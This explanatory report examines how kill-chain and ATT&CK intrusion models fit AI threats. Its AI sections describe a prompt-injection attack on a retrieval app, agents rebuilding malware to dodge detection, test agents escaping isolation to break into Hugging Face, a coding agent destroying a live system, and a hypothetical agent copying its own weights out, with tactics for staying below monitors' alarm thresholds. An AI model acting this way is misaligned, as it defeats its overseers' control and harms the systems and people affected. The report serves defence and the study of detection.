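# Staged intrusion models such as the cyber kill chain applied to AI threats

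## Intrusions in stages, and why the idea is applied to AI

In a computer intrusion, someone gains access to a computer system without permission and uses that access to spy, steal, alter or destroy. This rarely takes a single act. The intruder has to find a way in, stay in, reach the machines that matter and then do what they came for, and security teams treat each step as a chance to notice and stop them. The best-known version of this idea is the kill chain, a model that divides an attack into ordered stages, each of which the attacker must complete to reach the goal. The phrase comes from American military targeting doctrine. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, all then at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, applied it to computer networks in their 2011 paper *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. Researchers now ask whether a similar model could give warning that an AI system is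 slipping out of the control of the people responsible for it.

### One break-in, from first access to theft

In late 2013 thieves stole the card details of some 40 million customers of the American retailer Target. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the theft from press reports and outside experts' analyses. Congressional staff wrote it before Target had finished its own forensic examination, so parts of the account are informed guesses.

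The attack on Target began at Fazio Mechanical Services, a Pennsylvania refrigeration contractor that had remote access to Target's network for billing and project management. At least two months before the main theft, attackers sent Fazio emails carrying malicious software (malware) and stole its login. They entered Target's network on 12 November. Over about the next two weeks, they installed card-stealing malware on a small number of tills, and by 30 November it was running on most of Target's tills. It copied card data from each till's memory before the till passed the data on for payment. Also on 30 November, the attackers installed malware on a Target server to send the stolen data out. From 2 December, that malware sent the data to servers abroad during shopping hours, when the network was busy enough to hide the transfers. Target's executives testified that they knew nothing of the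 breach until the Department of Justice contacted them on 12 December.

The time between an intruder's first access and its discovery is the dwell time. At Target it was thirty days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, and 122 days for the espionage cases among them. An advanced persistent threat, or APT, is a skilled, well-funded intruder who pursues a chosen target over months or years. Hutchins and his co-authors designed the kill chain with APTs in mind. It is doubtful whether Target's thieves were in that class. An executive at the security firm McAfee called their malware "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", while an official at the Department of Homeland Security called it "incredibly sophisticated".

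Once inside, the attackers had to get from the edge of the network, probably a billing portal, to the tills. Moving from one compromised system to others in the same environment is called lateral movement, and the committee's staff could not establish how the attackers did it. The attackers also needed command and control, a channel for directing compromised machines. They evidently had one, since they updated their malware twice after installing it.

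All this left indicators, which are observable traces that suggest an intrusion, such as a file, an address or a pattern of behaviour. Target's antivirus software flagged malicious behaviour on a server around 28 November. From 30 November, a separate malware-detection tool raised an urgent alert each time the attackers installed a version of their data-removal software, and it identified the addresses of the outside servers that would receive the data. The first urgent alert came about two days before the attackers sent out any card data. Target's security team did not react, and had not switched on the setting that would have let the tool delete the malware automatically. The alert carried only a generic label, and the Senate Commerce Committee staff thought the team might have taken it for a false alarm, which is an easy mistake on a network where tools raise alerts constantly.

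### What every staged model assumes

Staged models rest on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker must pass through the stages. Hutchins and colleagues called the sequence a chain because breaking any link interrupts the whole: "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". If the stages are necessary, the attacker has to succeed at all of them, and a defender can stop the intrusion by blocking any one. This reverses the familiar pessimistic view that the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once.

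The other assumption is that each stage leaves something a defender can see. The Lockheed Martin model has seven stages, from researching a target to acting on the final objective, and lists a way to detect each one. These include web traffic analysis for the first stage, an alert employee who spots a suspicious email for a later one, and audit logs for the last.

Neither assumption always holds, and the Target case casts doubt on both. The first stages took place on Fazio's computers, which Target could not watch and which Fazio protected with a free consumer product that did no real-time monitoring. The attackers then entered Target's network with a working login, so a defender watching for a forced entry there would not have seen one. Traces can also expire before anyone looks for them. Kutscher describes malware that stays for nearly 400 days on network devices too simple to run security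 software, while organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days, so by the time anyone finds the intruder, the record of how they got in is gone.

The alerts of 30 November were accurate and early, but they had no effect. A trace is useful only if it reaches a person or system that can act on it in time. A step that leaves such a trace is called a detection point. A model may list many stages but contain few detection points.

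### Three things people mean by "AI kill chain"

Writers on AI security use the phrase "AI kill chain" for three situations that have little in common beyond the vocabulary.

Sometimes an AI threat is a human attacker who uses AI as a tool. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude, the company's AI model, at every point in its operations against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI workflows researched targets, set up and sent deceptive emails, ran commands on victims' machines and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Whenever a security product recognised the group's malware, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) rebuilt it until the product no longer recognised it. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine the workflows. Such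 attacks follow the same stages as earlier ones and still serve human aims, but the pace changes. Anthropic warns that a capable group could, at least in theory, get round new detections faster than defenders can develop them.

In other writing, the AI application is the target. NVIDIA's blog post *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* divides such an attack into five stages: recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. Its worked example is a question-answering system that draws on a database of documents, some copied from a public forum. An attacker writes a forum post containing hidden instructions. When an innocent user later asks about the same topic, the system retrieves the post, the model follows the instructions, and confidential documents leak to the attacker. NVIDIA explicitly distinguishes this framework from models of attackers who use AI. The defences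 also differ, consisting largely of filtering the model's inputs and checking its outputs.

The rest of this report concerns the remaining sense, in which the AI system is itself the intruder and no human directs the break-in. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) profiles such a system with the methods that analysts use for criminal gangs and foreign intelligence services. It cautions that talk of an AI "pursuing goals" or "evading detection" may suggest intentions that the underlying computation does not have. The paper, published in June 2026, reports that nobody had yet confirmed a real case on which to test its frameworks. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), Hugging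 Face's engineers described the episode in standard security terms, such as initial access and lateral movement.

These three senses overlap. An agent that an outsider has hijacked can attack the company that runs it, which makes it target, tool and intruder at once. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) defines the study of AI as an attacker in terms of agents acting at someone's direction, but adds that most of the same work would help if a model began to attack without anyone directing it. It also says that agents are hard to fit into existing models of attack because they receive broad access to internal systems, as employees do, but can operate at great scale, as outside attackers can.

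### Sudden harm and accumulated harm

The outcome that people fear most from an AI intruder is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain. An AI policy practitioner whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed complained that the term covers a "very wide spectrum". At its loosest, it includes both a chatbot that bypasses one of its restrictions and a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown worldwide. The definition used here covers only serious cases, where regaining control is in doubt.

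A rogue deployment, a narrower and more practical notion, is an AI system running or acting outside the authority and safeguards of those responsible for it. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* sorts possible catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment, and allows that the AI itself, a disloyal employee, an outside hacker or some combination of them might cause one. A rogue deployment can be short and reversible; OpenAI's agents fit the definition in July, and OpenAI contained them. It therefore makes sense for anyone hoping to prevent a loss of control to watch for rogue deployments, and even more sense to watch for the preparation that comes before them.

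But harm can also come from a single act, without any preparation. Bollinger and colleagues recount a December 2025 case from Amazon's cloud business in which a coding agent with a routine bug to fix instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, taking the service down for 13 hours. The agent already had the access it needed. A staged model is almost no help here, because the attack, if it can be called one, has only one stage, and the damage is the first visible sign of it. Limiting what the agent may do, or requiring a person to approve drastic actions, would help more.

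The same paper also describes a slower hypothetical case. An agent inside an AI laboratory obtains increasing computing capacity over several weeks through requests that look legitimate. It uses compromised credentials to copy its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to outside servers. By the time researchers notice the unusual consumption and try to isolate the system, several copies are running elsewhere. This is cumulative preparation, a build-up of access, resources or knowledge through steps that each look minor.

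Staged models seem more useful against this kind of harm because a path with many steps gives the defender many chances to notice something. Two or three faint traces may be stronger evidence together than any of them is alone. Intervening is also easier between the first trace and the harm, since turning down a request for computing capacity takes far less work than hunting for copies of a model on other people's servers. A staged model may help even against a decisive act if the AI has to assemble the means for it beforehand.

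The survey *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) warns that malicious behaviour can be split across agents, tools or time so that each event is too minor to trigger an alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold produces more false alarms, which an overworked team learns to ignore. The steps can also follow one another quickly. Human campaigns unfold over weeks or months, but Bollinger and colleagues estimate that an AI agent could acquire resources in hours. A kill chain is little help against gradual harm that involves no intruder, as when people come to depend on AI systems and hand over one decision after another until they have lost their influence, without any system having crossed a line. It is better suited to cases where an AI system has to do several distinct things, in a rough order, before it can do serious damage.

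Here, timing matters as much as detection. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that watch AI agents, measures whether and how early a monitor catches rogue behaviour, on the grounds that an alert after the fact helps only investigators. OpenAI conceded after the July intrusion that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

A stage is worth watching if the AI system cannot reach the harmful outcome without it, if it leaves a trace visible to someone with the power to act, and if the trace appears early enough for that person to act. Which stages of a rogue deployment, if any, meet these three conditions?

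## The Lockheed Martin kill chain

When Lockheed Martin published its kill chain in 2011, most organisations defended their networks by running antivirus software, installing patches for software flaws, and cleaning up after anything that got through. This had worked against viruses and worms, which spread by themselves and exploit any flaw they find. Hutchins and colleagues argued that it failed against advanced persistent threats because defenders wrongly assumed that the response should begin after a break-in and that break-ins come from flaws somebody could have fixed. A skilled attacker may use a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not patched.

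"Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns and Intrusion Kill ..." (2011) proposed studying attackers as well as the flaws they exploit. A group that targets the same company for years leaves evidence with each attempt, even the failed ones, and defenders can use it to prepare for the next. Sorting that evidence requires a description of what an attacker has to do.

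Hutchins and colleagues borrowed the kill chain from military doctrine, which sets out six steps for striking an enemy: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The US Air Force had used these steps to look for gaps in its own surveillance that it needed to close. Hutchins and colleagues instead applied the idea to an attacker's steps, to look for places where defenders could interrupt them. Earlier models had also broken an enemy's attack into stages, including one of improvised bomb attacks that ran from the bombers' funding to the attack itself. In computer security, Mandiant had published a staged model in 2010, but it dealt with what intruders do once they are in, and it did not match stages to defences.

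### The seven stages

*When Failure Is Not an Option* (Pietras, 2015) follows an imaginary attack on Lockheed Martin through all seven stages, describing what the attacker does alongside what the company's analysts can see.

The kill chain starts with reconnaissance, in which the attacker chooses and researches targets. An attacker targeting Lockheed Martin browses its website, downloads its annual report and collects contact details for employees, suppliers and customers. These visits leave traces in the web server's logs, including the search terms that led the visitor there and the browser's language setting. The company's analysts can read those logs, but investors and journalists leave similar traces. If the attacker does the research on a social network or a conference website, only the people who run that site can see the activity.

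In the weaponization stage, the attacker combines code that exploits a flaw with malware that gives remote access, and hides both in an ordinary-looking file, here a copy of the annual report. Nobody at Lockheed Martin can watch this, because it happens on the attacker's computer. But an analyst who gets hold of the file can find traces of how it was made, such as the way the attacker scrambled the hidden code.

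The attacker then emails the file to an employee, which is the delivery stage. The company's incident response team found that from 2004 to 2010 APTs mostly delivered files through email attachments, websites and USB drives. The message carries a sender's address, the internet address it came through and the file. Mail filters can inspect all three, and a suspicious recipient can see some of them. In Pietras's example, a sensor blocks the email, stores the attachment and alerts an analyst.

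In the exploitation stage, the employee opens the attachment and the hidden code runs. The code usually takes advantage of a flaw in a program or operating system, though an attacker can also persuade the user to run it. The evidence is now on the employee's computer, where a document reader has begun to issue commands. Security software on that computer can detect this, but it has to look for odd behaviour because a zero-day will not match any list of known attacks.

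During installation, the code puts a backdoor on the machine so that the attacker can come back. Installation leaves new files, which the same security software may catch and an investigator may find months later. In the command and control stage, the backdoor contacts a server on the internet and waits for instructions. Anyone monitoring the company's outgoing traffic can see the connection. Pietras assumes that the company already knows the server's domain is malicious and blocks it. An unfamiliar server whose traffic looks like ordinary web requests is much harder to spot.

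The attacker pursues their goal only in the seventh stage, actions on objectives. They may gather passwords, move to other machines as a legitimate user, package data and send it out, or alter and destroy it. The logs of the machines and accounts involved record much of this activity, but an analyst can't recognise it without knowing what those accounts normally do.

### Matching defences to stages

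For each stage, Hutchins and colleagues list what a defender can do under six headings borrowed from American military doctrine on information operations: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. At the exploitation stage, for instance, monitoring software on the computer detects the attack, a patch denies it altogether by removing the flaw, and a memory protection built into the operating system disrupts it once it has begun. Degrading means slowing the attacker down, and deceiving means giving them something false. Their entries for delivery and for command and control, in plainer words, are these:

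| Action | Delivery | Command and control |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | An alert employee notices the email | A network monitor flags the traffic |
| Deny | A web filter blocks the malicious site | A firewall rule blocks the connection |
| Disrupt | Antivirus software stops the file in transit | A prevention system cuts the connection off |
| Degrade | A queue holds messages back | A "tarpit" slows the connection to a crawl |
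| Deceive | (none) | False address records send the backdoor to the wrong server |
| Destroy | (none) | (none) |

The entry for "destroy" is blank at every stage. Armed forces can destroy an enemy's equipment, but a company that attacked an intruder's servers would probably break the law.

The other blanks in the table are places to spend money. The table also gives a fairer measure of past performance than a count of blocked attacks. The paper illustrates this with a campaign of three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and find a zero-day exploit in the blocked file that they have no protection against. In March the attackers send the same exploit, packaged differently and through different infrastructure. The defences that worked in December miss it, so something further down the chain has to stop the attack. By June the defenders have protection at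 every stage from weaponization to command and control. A count of blocked attacks would show three successes, even though the defenders came much closer to failure in March than in the other two attempts.

Keeping such a table up to date takes a lot of people and equipment. Pietras reported that Lockheed Martin's sensors recorded 1.75 billion events a day in 2015. Howard (2022), in *Kill chain models*, calls the original idea brilliant but complains that it came with little detail on how to collect information on attackers, analyse it, and put the resulting defences in place.

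### Three emails in March 2009

The paper describes a real case that began on 3 March 2009, when someone emailed five people about committees of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, under the name of a real employee of the institute. All five had received similar malicious emails before. The attached PDF exploited a flaw in Adobe Reader that Adobe had acknowledged on 19 February but would not patch until 10 March, so even fully patched systems were vulnerable. Lockheed Martin's incident response team caught the attachment.

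The analysts then took the file apart and found the exploit code, an installer, a backdoor and the address of the server that the backdoor would have contacted. The file also held a harmless nomination form to show the victim. It was identical to one on the institute's website, which showed that the attackers had done research there. The team had started with an email blocked at the third stage and worked back to the first two stages and forward to the next three. Hutchins and colleagues call the backward part analysis and the forward part synthesis. They could not reconstruct the last stage, actions on objectives, because what an intruder does with a live connection depends on decisions they have not yet made. They list that stage as "N/A" for all three attempts.

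The next email arrived a day later and the third on 23 March. Comparing them stage by stage shows what the attackers changed and what they kept:

| Feature | 3 March | 4 March | 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Aeronautics committees | Missile defence conference | Celebrities without make-up |
| Sender's email address | First address | Unchanged | New |
| Internet address used to reach the webmail service | First address | New | Unchanged from 4 March |
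| Scrambling of the hidden code | One method, first key | Unchanged | Same method, new key |
| Exploit | Known flaw in Adobe's reader | Unchanged | Zero-day in PowerPoint |
| Backdoor and its server | First version | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The team recognised the second email by its sender's address. The third email came from a different sender, covered a different subject and had no PDF. The only delivery detail that still matched was an internet address, which the team had learned from the second email. If they had blocked that email without analysing it, they would have had one clue fewer on 23 March, when the attackers used a PowerPoint flaw that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew existed. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and patched it on 12 May. The team could not have recognised the attack by its exploit, but they were able to stop it because the attackers had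 reused other parts of their earlier attempts.

This is impressive, but it is a single case that the defenders chose and described themselves. The paper does not report how many attempts got past the same team. An attacker who changed everything at once would not show up in a study like this, because nothing would connect the new attempt to the old ones.

### Does one broken link defeat the attack?

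In IAPP's *In-depth on Incident Response* (2011), a digest for privacy professionals, Lockheed Martin's security chief, Chandra McMahon, describes the model's premise as "that the attacker has to be correct every step of the way". The company's current page on the model, *Cyber Kill Chain*, still says that adversaries "must complete" the seven steps.

The claim holds for a single attempt if every stage is necessary, since an email that never arrives cannot install anything. But the attackers of March 2009 failed on a Tuesday and tried again the next day. Only one attempt has to succeed, so blocking a link defeats a campaign only if the attacker cannot easily replace that link. Otherwise the attacker will keep trying as long as the likely gain from another attempt is worth the effort of changing whatever the defender has learned to recognise.

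Hutchins and colleagues knew this. Their fuller argument is that attackers reuse tools and servers because building new ones every time would be too expensive. Defenders who recognise every reused part force the attacker to replace them all together, and a defender who adapts faster than the attacker keeps the advantage. Hutchins and colleagues did not measure these costs and left modelling them to later research.

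Cloppert, one of the three authors, ranks the links by how hard they are to replace. In *Security Intelligence*, written for the security training company SANS, he points out that an attacker can change a forged sender's address at will but needs somewhat longer to find another mail server that will forward a stranger's messages. He advises analysts to look for whatever changes least, such as the way an attacker packs malware into a file, which often stays the same while much else changes.

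The March 2009 emails only partly fit this ranking. The attackers kept their backdoor and packing method, as Cloppert would expect, but they also kept an internet address and replaced the exploit with a zero-day, which was probably the most valuable thing they had. One likely reason is that they could not tell why their emails were failing. An attacker who does not know which stage failed may change the wrong one, so it helps defenders to block attacks without revealing how.

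Howard defends the claim with a thought experiment about Sandworm, a Russian military hacking group. If its attacks involve 100 steps, a defender has a countermeasure for each, and Sandworm uses a new zero-day at step 37, the other 99 countermeasures will still stop it. This assumes that those 99 still work, which Howard's own essay gives a reason to doubt. Howard writes that hackers could change the indicators defenders once collected "at the drop of a hat", and had often done so before the countermeasures were in place. The argument is much stronger for countermeasures aimed at an attacker's habits than for lists of bad addresses.

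AI further weakens the assumption that attackers will reuse their tools. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic described in 2026 had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. The 2009 attackers used the same backdoor three times in three weeks, presumably because writing a new one took effort. If AI agents could have done that work, the attackers would have had little reason to keep the same backdoor, and the defenders would have lost one of the few links between the third email and the others.

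### Where the model fits badly

Critics have long pointed out that defenders cannot see the first stages. MITRE's *A New Cyber Defense Playbook*, a 2012 paper from an American non-profit that does research for the government, compares the kill chain to film of a football game in which "we can only see the second half". It also gives the standard reply, that careful study of the second half reveals how the opponent played the first. The 2009 case supports this. Cloppert makes a similar point about weaponization, which a victim never sees happen but can often detect in the file that arrives.

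He concedes more about reconnaissance, writing that it is often indistinguishable from normal activity and that there are "precious few cases" in which an analyst can tie it with confidence to a later attack. The view in a SANS webcast he gave with a product manager from DomainTools is more optimistic: attackers preparing an attack leave subtle clues that defenders can find in internet domain records. DomainTools sells that kind of information, so the claim calls for some caution, but it is sound when an attacker registers new domains for the attack. Mostly, his reply shows that defenders can learn about the early stages after the fact, which prepares them for the attacker's next attempt. Against an attacker they have not seen before, the first real detection point is usually delivery, two stages later than the diagram suggests.

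A more damaging criticism is that the model describes only one kind of attack, in which malware crosses a boundary from outside. Hutchins and colleagues define an intrusion as requiring the aggressor to "develop a payload to breach a trusted boundary". An insider already has legitimate access and need not do this, and an outsider with a stolen login can look very much like an insider. Malone (2016), in *Using an Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model to Increase Attack Resiliency*, quotes the security specialist Patrick Reidy, who found the model excellent for external attacks but said it "doesn't exactly work for insider threats".

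Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) reports that an intruder entered Lockheed Martin's network around May or early June 2011 using a business partner's valid login, including the partner's SecurID token, a device that supplies login codes. Hackers had breached RSA, the company behind SecurID, a few months earlier. "We almost missed it," said Steve Adegbite, Lockheed Martin's director of cybersecurity. His team took the intruder for a new person in the department until the account set off alarms by collecting data, in stages, that had nothing to do with the partner's work. Adegbite said that no information was lost and credited the framework as a whole. One layer of it refuses data even to properly logged-in users who have no valid reason to need it.

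This case can be used to argue for or against the kill chain. Lockheed Martin presents it as a success for the model, and its analysts did stop a theft at the last stage. But there was apparently no malicious email, exploit or backdoor inside the company's network. The intruder had bypassed the stages that are compulsory in the model, so defences built for those stages had nothing to detect. The account also comes from the company's own head of cybersecurity, speaking at an industry conference. He added that the framework had cost millions of dollars and made sense only for organisations likely to attract an APT.

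Microsoft's introduction to the cyber kill chain says that attackers no longer always follow every stage. They also return to earlier stages, as when an intruder who has taken over one machine explores the network from there, picks another machine, breaks into it and starts again. Cloppert replies that the attacker's progress matters rather than the sequence, because it tells the defender how much damage to expect and how much to investigate. He says some stages can run in parallel and the early ones can change places.

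That answers the complaint about order, but the model still has no good place for looping. Analysts have put lateral movement, for example, in three different stages. Hutchins and colleagues put it in the seventh, actions on objectives, while Cloppert put it under command and control in his own six-stage version. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee discussed it under installation when they applied the model to the Target theft. In that case the attackers went through much of the chain at Fazio, the refrigeration contractor, and then through part of it again at Target. The staff had to treat the two break-ins as one, so their delivery stage includes the infected emails to Fazio, while their exploitation stage covers different malware on Target's own tills and servers.

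Six of the seven stages cover getting in and setting up a connection. Almost everything an intruder does afterwards, possibly for months, falls into the last stage. This is a serious weakness when the model is applied to slow intrusions.

### The Unified Kill Chain

Several people have tried to repair the model. Malone, who called the original a "legacy" version, added further chains for what happens after entry. The best-known repair is the Unified Kill Chain, which Paul Pols developed in 2017 in a master's thesis at Leiden University. Pols, in *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, combined Lockheed Martin's stages with the tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of what intruders have been seen to do, sorted by purpose. The result has 18 phases in three groups. In its later form they are:

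| Part of the attack | Phases |
|---|---|
| Getting in | Reconnaissance; resource development (acquiring servers and tools); delivery; social engineering (manipulating people); exploitation; persistence (keeping access); defence evasion; command and control |
| Moving through the network | Pivoting (using one machine as a relay to reach others); discovery; privilege escalation (gaining greater rights); execution; credential access (stealing logins); lateral movement |
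| Reaching the goal | Collection; exfiltration (sending data out); impact (damaging or altering systems); objectives |

In this model, an attacker may skip phases, repeat them or take them in a different order. The intruder with the SecurID token fits the 2011 model poorly but is easy to describe in this one, as someone who started with a stolen login, collected data and failed to exfiltrate it. This model also has a separate phase for lateral movement, which covers how the Target thieves moved through the network between getting in and sending the data out.

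Pols drew on two kinds of attack. Three cases were tests by the red team at Fox-IT, a Dutch security company whose clients pay the team to hack them. The others were attacks by Fancy Bear, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. BSidesLV's *Paul Pols*, a conference biography, lists him as a technical lead among Fox-IT's own hackers. He therefore knew his material well, and for the test attacks he could find out what the attackers had done at every step, which investigators of a real intrusion seldom can. But the set of cases is small, and a paid test has an agreed scope and an end date, so it is weak evidence of how an intruder who can wait a year would behave.

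An attacker must complete all seven of Lockheed Martin's stages but can skip most of Pols's 18 phases. The longer list fits more intrusions and gives defenders more places to look, but blocking one phase no longer stops an attacker who can go round it. Defenders therefore have to work out which phases a particular attacker cannot avoid. For someone who wants to steal data, these are probably collection and exfiltration, however they got in. Lockheed Martin caught its intruder in those phases in 2011.

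## The MITRE catalogue of attacker tactics and techniques

Pols took many of his phases from ATT&CK, which MITRE began in 2013 during a research project on spotting intruders already inside a Windows network, and published in 2015. ATT&CK at first divided up the part of an attack that Lockheed Martin's kill chain puts into its last stage. It has since grown to include the attacker's preparation.

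ATT&CK is a reference work, not a model of how an attack must unfold. MITRE (2026) describes it as "grounded in real-world observations", so it records what intruders have already done and is always a little behind current attacks.

### How MITRE organises the catalogue

A tactic in ATT&CK is the intruder's immediate purpose, such as persistence, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Many techniques have sub-techniques. The lowest level is procedures, the specific things a known group or piece of malware did. MITRE presents the catalogue as a matrix with a column for each tactic and its techniques underneath.

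Company networks, mobile phones and industrial control systems each have their own matrix. The one for company networks is called Enterprise. In version 20, the current one, it has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, and covers 178 groups of intruders, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. The tactics are reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, stealth, defence impairment, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, command and control, exfiltration and impact.

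Two of these tactics date from April 2026, when MITRE split the old tactic of defence evasion into stealth and defence impairment, according to its *Updates* (2026). The security company Positive Technologies explains the difference in *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026). Stealth means blending in while the security tools keep running, whereas defence impairment means switching them off or tampering with them, for instance by deleting logs. Some techniques belong to both tactics.

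In October 2025, MITRE also replaced ATT&CK's old detection notes with "detection strategies" (*Updates*, 2025). Each strategy contains one or more analytics, which describe the behaviour to look for and the logs that would show it. Version 20 of ATT&CK has 703 strategies for company networks, almost one for every technique and sub-technique.

### From a catalogue entry to an alarm

Windows can schedule a program to run later, every morning, or whenever the machine starts. Backup software and updaters depend on this, and intruders use it too because a scheduled task can restart their malware after a reboot. ATT&CK lists this as sub-technique T1053.005, Scheduled Task, part of a broader technique that also covers other operating systems. *T1053.005*, from the security vendor Glexia, reproduces the ATT&CK entry, which lists several ways to create a task, including a command-line tool, a graphical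 menu and Windows' scripting interfaces.

The matching strategy is MITRE's *Detection of Suspicious Scheduled Task Creation and Execution on Windows* (2025). It tells defenders to look for someone creating, changing or deleting a task, followed by the Windows scheduling service running a program. Hidden tasks and tasks created by an unexpected user deserve particular attention. To use the strategy, a company needs to collect the separate numbered events that Windows can log when someone creates or changes a task, along with records of each program that starts, which come from a monitoring tool called Sysmon.

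Somebody still has to turn this into a rule that a computer can run. Roth (2019), in *Scheduled Task Creation Via Schtasks.EXE*, did so for Sigma, a public collection of detection rules that works with many security products. The rule raises an alert when a user runs the schtasks command-line tool with an instruction to create a task. *Scheduled Task/Job*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), reproduces an earlier version of the rule. That version excludes tasks created by Windows' own accounts, lists "administrative activity" and "software installation" as likely false alarms, and gives the alert a priority of "low". The rule does detect task creation, but a busy analyst would probably never look at the alert.

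It also detects only one of several ways to create a task. Chronicle, a Google security product, could raise an alert on the same command, and CTID rated its coverage of the sub-technique as "minimal".

Malicious scheduled tasks are hard to detect because creating a scheduled task is normal. *The Detection Gap*, a security vendor's guide for analysts, says that intruders abuse scheduled tasks "precisely because legitimate use is so common", and advises checking who created the task, what it launches and how it runs. Because MITRE cannot know the right values for every network, its *Cross-Platform Behavioral Detection of Scheduled Task/Job Abuse* (2025) leaves some fields for each organisation to fill in, such as which accounts should not create tasks.

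CTID (2024) called techniques such as creating a scheduled task "ambiguous" and looked for other techniques that tend to come before or after them in real attacks. A new scheduled task is weak evidence of an attack by itself, but much stronger evidence if the same account dumped a list of passwords ten minutes earlier. Systems that link techniques into one attack rely on the same reasoning.

### Why the matrix is not a chain

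The matrix's 15 tactics are not sequential stages like the seven in the kill chain. Roth's rule has three tactic labels (execution, persistence and privilege escalation) because a scheduled task can serve any of those purposes. According to the ATT&CK entry, intruders can also use one to run programs remotely during lateral movement, so the same command might come early or late in an intrusion.

Intruders can also skip or repeat columns, as they can with Pols's phases. Someone working through a large network may repeat discovery, credential access and lateral movement on every machine they reach, and may skip impact if they only want to read the files.

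ATT&CK drops the kill chain's assumption that an attacker must pass through every stage. It keeps the assumption that each step leaves a trace and develops it much further, by identifying the trace and the log that records it.

### What "coverage" measures

Security vendors often advertise how much of ATT&CK their products cover, meaning the share of techniques for which a product has at least one detection rule. In a 2020 survey, 57% of security professionals said they used ATT&CK to judge how well their security products worked.

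*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) examines whether that trust in the number is justified. It compares the technique labels on the rules of three commercial products, as of October 2022, with the 191 techniques then in the Enterprise matrix. Carbon Black covered 55% of the techniques, Splunk 52% and Elastic 48%. Sigma's public rule collection covered 79%.

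Many of the rules were ones that analysts rarely get round to. When the researchers counted only rules that the vendors rated as high-risk, Splunk's coverage fell to 25% and Elastic's to 26%. Carbon Black publishes severity scores instead of risk scores, and on that measure its coverage fell only to 46%, so the drop depends heavily on how a vendor grades its rules.

Coverage was also uneven across the matrix:

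| Tactic | Techniques covered by all three products | Techniques covered by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 0% | 40% |
| Initial access | 56% | 78% |
| Persistence | 63% | 95% |
| Privilege escalation | 85% | 92% |
| Discovery | 27% | 80% |
| Lateral movement | 22% | 56% |
| Collection | 24% | 71% |
| Command and control | 19% | 69% |
| Exfiltration | 11% | 44% |

The products were strong on persistence and privilege escalation but weak on exfiltration, which data theft almost always requires. The weakness is less alarming than it looks because exfiltration had only nine techniques, so one more or less changes the percentage considerably, and because these products mainly watch individual computers, whereas a network monitor is better placed to detect data leaving. Still, the overall score would not show a company that relied on it to choose a product where the gaps were.

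Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. Virkud and colleagues read MITRE's description of each one to find out why. They judged that 21 had no effective detection method, and MITRE acknowledges this in its entries for 14 of those. Another 13 techniques target systems other than the computers the products monitor, and eight take place on third-party platforms, such as social media. Four require the defender to trace a chain of connected events, which products that match one event at a time often cannot do. A vendor could still write rules for many of these techniques and advertise a higher score, but its customers would get more false alarms.

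Next, the researchers checked whether products use the labels in the same way. They found 37 threats (malware, software flaws and groups of attackers) that at least two products named in their rules. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared a technique label, and the products agreed completely on only one threat.

Some of that disagreement is harmless, since two rules about the same group may look for different behavior. But Virkud and colleagues also found near-identical rules with different labels. Elastic and Splunk both raise an alert when someone uses certain options of a standard Windows tool for looking up internet names. Elastic labels this "command and control", while Splunk labels it "exfiltration". An analyst using Elastic would think an intruder was directing the machine from outside, and one using Splunk would think data was leaving it.

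A member of MITRE's staff told the researchers that this variety might not be a problem and could even be a good thing. That is fair if experienced analysts use ATT&CK to explain an alert to each other, but it is a weak argument for using coverage as a score. MITRE does not make that argument, and its guidance warns users not to treat the matrix as a bingo card. A risk-assessment company told the researchers that some of its customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

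Coverage figures also go out of date. Carbon Black's rules covered 105 techniques in 2022. The same number would be 46% of today's 227, even if the product were no worse. After the April split, SCYTHE, a security vendor, told defenders to update any board reports that quoted tactic counts or coverage percentages. MITRE's own researchers now want to replace the single score. "Beyond the Heatmap", a CTID blog post, proposes measuring "implementation coverage" and detection quality instead. That would at least distinguish a product that catches one way of scheduling a task from one that catches them all.

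### Does a longer list of techniques mean a more dangerous attacker?

Analysts have also judged attackers by how many techniques they use, on the theory that someone who can use many is probably skilled and well funded. AI might make that inference unreliable, since a beginner can now ask a model to do the difficult parts.

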